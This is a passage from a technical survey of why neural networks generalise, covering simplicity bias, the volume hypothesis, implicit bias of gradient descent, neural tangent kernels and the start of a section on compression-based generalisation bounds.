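Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested whether randomly chosen weights produce some functions more often than others in a small network. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. The network can produce almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion settings of the weights at random and counted how often each function came up.

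Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), a pattern known as Zipf's law, so the most common had a probability of about 1 per cent. The choice of distribution for the weights made little difference. If the law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so.

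Checking whether the common functions are also simple requires a measure of complexity. The ideal one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list of answers, but no general method can compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads the list from left to right and counts the new patterns it contains. A list that alternates between yes and no has a low complexity, and an irregular one has a high complexity. All the common functions turned out to have low complexity K(f), in line with the bound

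P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest possible probability. This preference goes by the name of simplicity bias. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory and applies to many kinds of map besides networks. It does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias must take this form. The finding does not depend on the Lempel-Ziv measure either, since probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical expression for the function.

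The number of weights affects the bound only through a and b. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore expect that adding weights to a network that can already express every function will hardly change its bias.

They also tested larger networks on images. Using a Gaussian process to approximate very wide networks, they estimated how likely random weights are to sort all 10,000 training images correctly into two groups. As with Wilson's Gaussian process, the probability of matching the labels fell as they replaced more of them with random ones. Here it fell by many orders of magnitude.

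### Weakening the bias

These results show that networks have a simplicity bias and predict well, but some other property could explain the good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore varied the strength of the bias. They used the same seven inputs and a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units, and drew the weights from a normal distribution whose width they controlled with a parameter σ_w. Large values of σ_w put the network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and this weakens its preference for simple functions. For each setting they estimated P(f) from 100 million random draws.

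They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one uniformly at random gives test answers no better than guessing. Networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. This is expected, because no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible targets, so a bias towards simple functions can help only when the target is simple.

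Modestly weakening the bias makes complex functions much more likely as a group, because there are so many of them. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured at σ_w = 1. With a = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But each of these simplest functions has a probability of only about 3 in 10¹⁴, and complex functions account for nearly all the remaining probability.

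The case a = 1 corresponds to Zipf's law. If about 2^K functions are at least as simple as a given function of complexity K, its rank is about 2^K and its probability is about one divided by its rank. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves that efficient learning requires a distribution of this shape. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, some error on new data always remains, and if they fall faster, many targets become too hard to fit.

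Mingard and colleagues also restricted the learners to functions below a maximum complexity. Raising the maximum beyond the target's complexity made the function class exponentially larger, but it hardly changed the test error of the σ_w = 1 network, whose bias offset the larger number of functions. The test error did rise in proportion to the maximum for a learner that had no bias and chose uniformly among the functions that fit the training data.

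A weakness of this design is that σ_w also sets the scale of the initial weights, so a large value could harm training as well as weaken the bias. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the results without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this by the measured probability of each level of complexity, which reproduced the main features of the functions learned by trained networks for both values of σ_w. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger σ_w and more layers also led to more test errors, but those systems are too big for the same calculation.

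### From probability to error on new data

If randomly chosen weights tend to produce simple functions and the true function is simple, a network may generalise well even if the training algorithm does not itself favour simple functions. The volume hypothesis is the more precise claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data take up most of the volume. "Volume" means probability under the distribution from which we draw the weights. The direct way to test the hypothesis is guess and check, which draws weights at random until a setting fits every training example and then keeps that setting.

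Let p be the probability that a single draw gives a function that agrees with the true one everywhere. Guess and check takes 1/p draws on average to reach such a function, and it stops there at the latest, because the true function fits any training set. The draws don't depend on the data, so we could make them all beforehand. Guess and check therefore in effect chooses from a fixed list of about 1/p functions, even if the network can compute far more.

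A function on the list that is wrong on more than a share ε of new inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any function on the list does so is at most about e^(−εn)/p. Buzaglo and colleagues allow for the random length of the list and prove that a random fit has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

n > ( log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ) ) / ε,

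provided that p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5.

For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an error of 10 per cent and δ = 0.05, this takes 804 examples. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. By comparison, the standard bound for a finite class, applied to every setting of a million 8-bit weights, would require about 55 million examples. The share of bad fits also shrinks exponentially with more data. With 2,000 examples and the same p, fits that are wrong on 10 per cent or more of new inputs almost certainly make up less than a billionth of the volume.

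So log(1/p) plays the role that the number of parameters plays in classical theory. The argument requires error-free labels and a network that can represent the true function, and it is useful only if p is not too small. Giving each function a weight in advance leads to a similar result, as described in a later section.

### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues obtain a lower limit on p by supposing that a small network could have produced the labels. A larger network can imitate the small one in a huge number of ways. Take 100 inputs, a small network with five hidden units, a large one with 1,000, and no offsets. For the large network to compute the same function, it is enough that

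1. five of its hidden units copy the small network's units, which fixes 500 incoming and five outgoing weights, and
2. the other 995 units have outgoing weights of zero.

The incoming weights of those 995 units can then take any value, so only 1,500 of the 101,000 weights need specific values. If every weight is equally likely to take any of 256 values, one of which is zero, then p is at least 256⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. By the formula above, about 83,000 examples are enough for an error of 10 per cent. Someone who knew the right size and trained only the small network would need about 28,000, while a bound based on all the weights of the large network would give 5.6 million.

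In deeper networks, the surplus units also have to be disconnected from the copied units in the next layer. The number of examples needed then grows roughly with the geometric mean of the two networks' sizes. That number is much lower if each unit has its own scaling factor, as in networks with batch normalisation, because setting that factor and the offset to zero turns off the whole unit. The large network's width then adds only a term proportional to the number of its units.

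No one knows whether suitably small networks exist for real tasks. For ResNet50, an image classifier with an error of 25 per cent on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would require a network with a twentieth of the classifier's width and about 159,000 weights. They could not check whether such a network exists, because standard training might fail to find it.

Their main proof also requires weights that take a limited set of values. With continuous weights, the chance of drawing exactly zero, or an exact copy of another unit, is nil. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, overcome this for deep ReLU networks by letting each weight vary within a small range around its ideal value, and by limiting how much these deviations can change the output. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d approximates the truth closely. A random fit of a network of width W and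 depth D is then wrong by more than a set tolerance on a share of new inputs of at most about

wdWD/n,

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The extra factor d arises because small deviations can build up from layer to layer, and it is smaller for networks that dampen them.

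Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, which make it fit the wrong labels but change its output almost nowhere else. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is that share multiplied by W, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With one wrong label in 1,000, the bound is uninformative for networks wider than about 1,000 units.

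All these bounds get worse as the large network grows. They can explain why surplus weights do limited harm, but not why larger networks often predict better.

### Random fits against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues (2023), who proposed the volume hypothesis in its present form, compared guess and check with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. The two methods gave similar results, and they concluded that the good predictions come mostly from the architecture and that the training method is secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similar results to the way Chiang and colleagues had started their training.

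Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy when it started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study. Random fits, networks whose randomly drawn weights classified the images correctly without training, averaged 82.8 per cent. Such large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network fits the data, and training practically stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Smaller weights did not change the accuracy of random fits, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not alter its classifications. Nearly all the random fits improved when Peleg and Hein used them as starting points for SGD.

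SGD therefore finds better solutions than a typical random fit, at least with so few examples. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but barely changed the accuracy of random fits or the probability that random weights fit the training data, so the benefit of width in these tests must come from training. Adding layers made random fits less accurate, and SGD's accuracy either fell too or did not change. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture and do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

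Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, and guess and check cannot handle many more. Random guesses get all 32 yes-or-no labels right only about once in four billion attempts, and each further example halves the chance.

Yang and colleagues (2026) studied much larger training sets, using a method from molecular dynamics that estimates volumes without relying on random draws of weights that happen to fit the data. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), they found that in many tasks, most of the volume at low training loss consisted of networks that predicted as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

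Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they tested training sets of intermediate size. They used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, so measuring volume means counting weight settings. Their base model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. To estimate how many of these produce each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to enter combinations it has already visited often. The more a combination must be discouraged to even out the visits, the more settings produce it. The longest run took 645 hours.

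The table gives the base model's test accuracies, in per cent, on all ten MNIST digits. For random fits, the figure is the most common accuracy among the weight settings that classify every training example correctly.

| Training examples | Random fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

Gradient descent's lead over random fits shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. It also shrank overall, though not at every step, with a deeper model, with a wider model, and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Random fits also became more alike in test accuracy as the training set grew.

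These figures only partly support the explanation. A lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. Random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Even 600 examples is a small number, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones. Pakman and colleagues also found that wider networks gave slightly better random fits in five of six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect of width.

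Still, random fits do far better than chance. Guessing among ten digits is right 10 per cent of the time, so with 600 examples the parameter-function map and the training labels together account for 65 percentage points, and gradient descent adds 13.5. Mingard and colleagues similarly separate why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and they apply the simplicity bias only to the first question. With 30 examples, however, gradient descent contributes more than the map does, so the division depends on the amount of data.

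### Opposite effects of width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation because it is simple enough to allow proofs. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible because the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The model represents the table as a product of several weight matrices, as in a neural network, with or without activation functions between them. It is tested on how well it predicts measurements that the training data do not determine.

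Guess and check provably generalises worse as the matrices become wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This holds for linear models and for models with activation functions such as tanh. For linear models with suitably normalised random weights, guess and check also provably generalises better as depth increases, and becomes perfect in the limit. In the accompanying experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth tested.

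Intuitively, the product of two very wide random matrices has almost independent entries, so knowing some measurements reveals almost nothing about the others, while a long product of random matrices is close to rank one, so depth favours low rank, the kind of simplicity that helps on this task. The result for width may not apply to ordinary networks, because even extremely wide ones with random weights give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the training examples remain informative. The theorem's result for depth is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's experimental result. Whether guess and check can replace gradient descent therefore depends on the architecture and the task.

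### Whether volume is an explanation

Pakman and colleagues object to volume as a basic explanation, whatever the experiments show. Saying that most of the fitting volume generalises well nearly restates that a typical fit generalises well, which is what needed explaining. Whether a fit generalises well also depends on the labels of the test data, not only on the weights and the training set. Suppose we train the seven-input network on half of its input combinations and then reverse the correct answers for the other half. The same settings fit the training data and take up the same volume, but those that used to predict the other half well now get almost all of it wrong.

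Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore regard a large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, which one can measure from the architecture and the distribution of its weights before choosing a target function. Simplicity bias leads to good predictions only if the functions people want networks to learn are simple by the same measure. The researchers think this is likely for real-world problems, but leave open which measure of complexity best captures the regularities of real data.

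## How gradient descent selects one predictor among many

When many predictors fit the training data exactly, the third classical assumption fails, and gradient descent does not select among them as random sampling would. Its tendency to reach some of these predictors rather than others is called implicit bias, because no penalty term in the loss specifies it. This bias depends on both which functions the model can compute and how the weights encode them. A linear model with two coefficients is enough to show this.

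### One linear model written in two ways

In the earlier example, the model f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ is fitted to a single training example, x = (1, 2) with outcome y = 5. The squared loss (β·x − 5)² has the gradient 2(β·x − 5)x, so every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the coefficients. If they start at zero, they remain a multiple of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2). With n examples, each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, which is why gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm fit.

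Now write each coefficient as a difference of squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and train u and v instead. The function class is the same, because any β is still possible. Let all four weights start at a small number α, so that β starts at zero, and let the steps be infinitely small. With r = β·x − 5 for the current error, the weights change at the rates

duᵢ/dt = −4r·xᵢ·uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 4r·xᵢ·vᵢ.

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so the solution is exponential. If s stands for −4r added up over time, then uᵢ = α·exp(xᵢs) and vᵢ = α·exp(−xᵢs), which gives

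βᵢ = α²·( exp(2xᵢs) − exp(−2xᵢs) ).

Since x₂ is twice x₁, the exponent for β₂ is twice as large. For small α, this makes β₁ approximately α√β₂. When the model fits the example, β₂ is close to 2.5 and β₁ is still close to zero.

| Starting value α | Fitted coefficients | Prediction at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 2.52 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 2.73 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 3.89 |
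| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 4.00 |

All four fits have zero training error. As α shrinks, the coefficients approach (0, 2.5), and as α grows, they approach those that gradient descent finds when run directly on β.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general result for any number of examples and coefficients. If training from this start reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one that minimises

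α² · Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

We can see where this comes from by solving the one-point solution for its exponent, which gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = 2xᵢs. The left-hand side is the slope of the i-th term of the sum. If a predictor minimises such a sum among all those that fit the data exactly, its slopes must be a linear combination of the training inputs. Here the only training input is x, and the slopes are 2s times x.

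When α is large, each term is close to βᵢ²/(4α²), so training finds the fit with the smallest sum of squares. When α is tiny, the terms are nearly proportional to |βᵢ|, and training finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Gunasekar and colleagues had already proved this second limit in 2017. In the example, the absolute values add up to 3 for (1, 2) and to 2.5 for (0, 2.5), the lowest total of any exact fit.

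### What the starting weights change

Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values favours fits in which most coefficients are zero. Suppose only r of d inputs matter. As Woodworth and colleagues explain, training from tiny initial weights then needs a number of examples proportional to r·log d, while training from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. With d = 10,000 and r = 5, r·log d is about 46. Both models have 20,000 weights and fit their training data exactly, so neither the number of weights nor the training error can explain why only one predicts well.

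How small the initial weights must be depends on the data. If the input in the example were (1.8, 2), the two coefficients would grow at similar rates, and α = 0.01 would give about (0.70, 1.87). Reducing the first coefficient to 0.01 would require an α of about 10⁻¹². In general, Woodworth and colleagues found that reaching the sum-of-squares limit requires only a moderately large α, while reaching the other limit can require an exponentially small one. Tiny initial weights also make training slow, because the weights grow at a rate proportional to their size.

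In a deeper model, whose coefficients are differences of cubes, uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, the limit for tiny starting values is still the smallest sum of absolute values, but training gets close to it from larger starting values. For the input (1, 2), the first coefficient ends at 0.016 in the model with squares if the starting values have a square of 0.0001, and at about 0.0007 in the model with cubes if they have a cube of 0.0001.

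In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to its starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that this is not exactly true even for models whose coefficients βᵢ are differences of squared weights. Starting from tiny weights also does not always have the same effect as an explicit penalty on the squared weights. If the coefficients are differences of cubes, gradient descent from a tiny start minimises the sum of |βᵢ|, while the penalty would minimise the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/3).

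The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when those weights are large. If u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂, the large-start limit in the example moves from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), and the prediction at (2, 1) rises from 4 to 6.25. The tiny-start limit remains (0, 2.5). *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) extends the analysis to coefficients that are products of weights from two layers. If the starting weights are much larger in one layer than in the other, the model behaves more like one with a large start, even if the products are small. In a test where few inputs mattered, balanced layers worked best.

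### The neural tangent kernel

For a real network, an exact solution like the one above is out of reach, but an approximation near the starting weights θ₀ is available:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight. The approximate model is linear in θ, with these derivatives as its inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are by this list:

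K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

If K(x, x′) is large, a change in the weights that raises the output at x′ also tends to raise it at x.

Training on half the sum of squared errors moves the weights at the rate −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ). Multiplying by ∇f(x) gives the rate of change of the output at any input x:

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training error pushes the prediction at x in proportion to the similarity between x and that training input. If K stays the same throughout training, all these pushes add up to

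f(x; θ̂) = f(x; θ₀) + Σ aᵢ·K(x, xᵢ).

The n coefficients follow from requiring an exact fit to the training examples. If the n by n matrix **K** of similarities between training inputs is invertible, then a = **K**⁻¹(y − f₀), where f₀ lists the starting outputs on those inputs. This is the minimum-norm formula with gradients in place of inputs.

With a single example, the prediction moves from its starting value by K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁) times the initial error. In the linear model the kernel is the product x·x′, so the prediction at (2, 1) is 4/5 of 5, or 4. In the model with squares, the kernel at the start is 8α²·(x·x′). The factor 8α² cancels, so the kernel formula predicts 4 for every α. This agrees with the last row of the table but is far from the value in the first row.

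The formula also describes what happens if training stops early. The part of the training error along an eigenvector of **K** with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt), so the parts with large eigenvalues disappear first. In those parts, similar inputs have similar errors, so early stopping can avoid fitting noise that differs from one example to the next.

### Very wide networks

In a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ vⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x), whose starting weights are all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the kernel is an average over m independent units, so it approaches a fixed function as m grows. Training barely changes the kernel. The output's derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to 1/√m, and when all m units shift the output in the same direction, each weight has to move only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount. This is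 why infinitely wide networks are equivalent to a nonparametric kernel method, a result that Dive into Deep Learning credits to Jacot and colleagues (2018).

The limiting predictor has one coefficient for each training example and, like nearest-neighbour prediction, requires keeping all the training inputs. The kernel plays the role of the distance measure, and the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine it before any data arrive. Gradient descent still adjusts weights, but there are infinitely many of them, and the training data affect the predictions only through the n coefficients. This fills the gap in the first section's analogy with the one-neighbour rule by explaining what the network does between training points.

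Nonparametric methods learn more slowly than parametric ones because they are more flexible. For regression functions of d inputs with s derivatives, no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−2s/(2s+d)), a standard result in statistics. With s = 2 and d = 100, halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data, whereas the parametric rate of 1/n requires twice as much. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that ReLU networks whose size grows with the data can reach the nonparametric rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Their error can shrink much faster when the target is a composition of functions with few inputs each. If each of those functions has two inputs and two derivatives, the rate is n^(−2/3), and halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data. These results are for networks in which most weights are zero and the training loss is close to the lowest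 possible, and they do not show that gradient descent finds such networks.

### When the kernel moves

Theorists distinguish a kernel regime, also known as lazy training, in which K hardly changes, from a rich or feature-learning regime, in which K adapts to the data. The model with squares can be in either regime, depending on α. With α = 10, training changes its kernel by less than one part in ten thousand. With α = 0.01, the kernel starts as 0.0008·(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) and grows more than ten-thousandfold, ending close to 10·x₂x₂′. The similarity it assigns to two inputs then depends almost entirely on their second coordinates. The starting kernel weights both coordinates equally, so no calculation based on it could predict this result.

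The regime depends on the starting scale as well as the width. Woodworth and colleagues cite a proof by Chizat and colleagues that, for a broad class of models, a large enough starting scale leads to the kernel regime at any width. They then studied how scale and width combine in matrix factorisation, where a d by d table is written as UVᵀ and U and V each have k columns. If the entries of the product start with a typical size σ, the change between regimes comes at about σ = 1/√k. With 10,000 columns, a starting size of 0.1 is ten times the threshold, so a wide model can be in the kernel regime even though all its outputs start small. Their proof for matrix factorisation covers only a special type of measurement, but experiments on tables with missing entries showed the same pattern.

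Training in the kernel regime can do very badly at filling in a table's missing entries. It finds the table with the smallest sum of squared entries that matches the known ones. That table has a zero in every unknown place, so the model fits the known entries perfectly but learns nothing about the rest. When the weights start small enough, training instead comes close to minimising the sum of the table's singular values, which favours tables of low rank. If the true table is d × d and has rank r, on the order of d^1.2·r known entries are then enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table of rank 2, that is roughly 8,000 of the million entries.

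The rich regime can produce inductive biases that no fixed kernel has. Woodworth and colleagues mention an example in ReLU networks with a single input and unlimited width. Vanishingly small weight decay selects the function with the least total bending, measured by the integral of |f″(x)|, and experiments suggest that gradient descent has a similar bias without weight decay.

Networks used in practice do not seem to stay in the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting scales were right at the edge of it in their experiments with deep ReLU networks. They suggest that this may be a good compromise, since a smaller scale can improve predictions but makes training harder. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how much a network's kernel changed during training, as a multiple of its initial size. The change peaked at 4.8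 and settled at 2.4, whereas it would be close to zero in the kernel regime. This rules out a fixed kernel for that network but does not show how far the kernels of large models move. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that theorems about the lazy regime may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features.

### Errors that no test prediction can see

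Litman and Guo therefore let the kernel change. They treat the network's outputs on n training examples as a point in n-dimensional space (for one output per example) and add up how much the loss fell along each direction over all of training. The signal channel consists of the directions in which training lowered the loss, and the reservoir consists of those in which it didn't.

Suppose two training examples have the same input but different outcomes, 4 and 6. Any change in the weights changes both predictions equally, so training can bring them to 5 but cannot reduce the error further. The remaining errors are +1 and −1. The formula for df(x)/dt multiplies both by the same similarity, so their effects cancel at every input x. Litman and Guo prove the general result that an error in the reservoir produces no gradient, so it does not move the weights and cannot affect any prediction on new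 data, however much the kernel changes.

Litman and Guo also prove that, for squared loss, the change in the test outputs over any period of training equals a matrix multiplied by the change in the training outputs. If the kernel is fixed, this matrix is the similarities between test and training inputs multiplied by **K**⁻¹. If the kernel moves, the matrix combines gradients from all of training. When they calculated it for the network whose kernel moved so much, the predicted and actual changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative difference of 16.5 per cent. The theorem is exact for infinitely small steps, so the difference probably comes from finite steps and numerical error.

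Such a matrix describes a training run but cannot forecast it, because calculating it requires the gradients at the test inputs throughout training. Litman and Guo show that training data alone cannot determine the test outputs. They construct two networks that have identical outputs, gradients and losses on the training set at every moment, but different outputs at a new input. To rule this out, they must assume that the network's output varies smoothly with its input. Their bound on the part of the change in test outputs that training outputs cannot predict shrinks as n^(−(m/d − 1/2)), where d is the dimension of the data and m is the number of derivatives. The bound is useful only when m is well above d, which limits it to low-dimensional data.

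### Where the noise goes

Litman and Guo use the two groups of directions to explain benign overfitting, which they attribute to label noise in the reservoir. This conflicts with their definition of the reservoir, which contains the errors that training leaves in place. A network that fits every label exactly has no such errors, so for squared loss, any noise it has fitted must have gone through the signal channel.

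Litman and Guo's own results support the same conclusion. For an exact fit with a fixed kernel, they calculate that noise of variance σ² increases the test error by σ² times a sum that measures how strongly the test predictions respond to each fitted direction. The sum can be small, as in the earlier example with a million minor directions, but the noise still affects the test predictions. In an experiment with 20 per cent label noise, the signal channel contained both correct and corrupted labels, and they had to introduce a separate measure of complexity to distinguish them. The reservoir explains why errors that training cannot remove are harmless, but not why fitted noise is often harmless too.

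Litman and Guo offer another argument for noise in the signal channel, based on stochastic gradient descent. Real structure pulls the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time T. Random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only as √T. Noise in a finite training set also pulls the weights steadily, because the same wrong labels recur. Litman and Guo bound the effect of this noise by a multiple of T/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, it could still accumulate steadily, though about 100 times more slowly than the effect of real structure.

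The bound on this steady pull holds only if replacing two training examples with fresh ones barely changes the network's gradients at the removed examples, at least along the noisy directions. This demanding condition comes close to assuming that the network does not memorise individual examples, which is much of what needs explaining. The theory also requires outputs that vary smoothly with the weights, which strictly excludes ReLU networks. The exact link between training and test outputs holds for squared loss but not for the log loss that most classifiers and language models use.

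The argument does lead to a practical rule. Within a batch of b examples, a weight should change only if the square of its average gradient exceeds the variance of its gradient across examples divided by b − 1. For a batch of 32 and an average gradient of 0.1, the standard deviation must be below about 0.56. Litman and Guo added a smoothed form of the rule to AdamW, a standard optimiser, and tested it where ordinary training tends to memorise:

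- A small transformer learning division modulo 97 from a quarter of the questions reached 95 per cent accuracy on the others after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW.
- A language model with half a billion weights learned from pairs of answers, 30 per cent of which had the better and worse answer swapped. It identified the better answer in 64.1 per cent of new pairs, compared with 56.6 per cent.
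- A network solving a physics equation from noisy starting data reached a set accuracy in 1,400 steps, compared with 3,300 for the best version of AdamW. Without a warm-up phase it needed 2,500.

These gains suggest that disagreement among examples is a useful sign of noise. They provide little evidence about the reservoir, since the rule uses only the mean and variance of gradients, and Litman and Guo mention an earlier method that weights updates similarly.

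### Training dynamics as a theory

The study of how networks change during training is now a research programme of its own. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. It aims to predict average behaviour, such as the loss or the typical size of a weight change, from the architecture, the data and the training rule, rather than to give worst-case guarantees for a function class.

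Simon and colleagues base their optimism on five bodies of work. First, some simplified models have exact solutions, including deep linear networks, the family that contains the model with squares. Second, limits such as infinite width separate lazy from feature-learning behaviour. Third, simple formulas, including the scaling laws in a later section, fit large-scale measurements. Fourth, researchers have learned to separate the effects of some training settings, so that, for instance, a step size chosen on a small network also suits a larger one. Fifth, different networks often develop similar internal representations. A further advantage is that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training and repeat the experiment with one thing changed.

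The programme is far from complete, as its supporters acknowledge. Simon and colleagues write that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the cases that matter. Dive into Deep Learning describes the theory so far more cautiously, as promising approaches and scattered results.

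The existing results do not yet form one theory. Zhao stresses that each approach identifies a real mechanism under its own assumptions, and that a scaling law can summarise measurements without explaining them. The kernel results require weights that barely move, the exact results for small initial weights concern linear functions, and Litman and Guo's strongest theorem requires squared loss, but none of these conditions holds for a large language model.

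Even a complete account of training would not settle whether the fit it reaches is the right one, because that depends on the source of the data, as it does with simplicity bias. If the true coefficients in the example at the start of this section are (0, 2.5), the fit from the tiny start predicts almost perfectly at the input (2, 1) and the fit from the large start is off by 1.5. If they are (1, 2), it is the other way round. Simon and colleagues concede that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise real data distributions.

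## Generalisation bounds from compressing a trained network

If new examples come from the same source as the training data, a predictor has a guarantee about its performance on them when it fits the training data and its description is short compared with the number of training examples. The guarantee does not require knowing how training chose the predictor. The underlying theorem is decades old, but researchers first obtained useful bounds from it for deep networks in 2017.

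### A separate penalty for each predictor

The theorem concerns a countable set of predictors h, such as all the networks that a computer can store for a given architecture. Before seeing the data, we give each predictor a prior probability P(h), so that the total is at most 1. Let R(h) be the expected loss on a new example and R̂(h) the average loss on n independent training examples, and suppose that losses always lie in an interval of length Δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the set satisfies

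R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2n) ).

Wilson gives a short proof. For a single h fixed in advance, the chance that the training loss is too low by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²), by Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded independent quantities. For each h, we set this exponential equal to P(h)·δ and solve for t, which gives the square root above. The chance that the bound fails for at least one h is then at most the sum of P(h)·δ over all h, which is at most δ.

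Because the bound holds for every predictor at once, it also holds for one chosen after looking at the data. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, any method can be used to choose it. The penalty depends on the prior probability P(h) of the chosen predictor h and on nothing else about the function class. The class may contain any number of networks that fit random labels, as long as the trained network has a reasonably high P(h).

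If every predictor has the same prior probability, this advantage disappears and the bound depends on the number of weights, as the earlier bound for a million 8-bit weights did.

### From a short file to a guarantee

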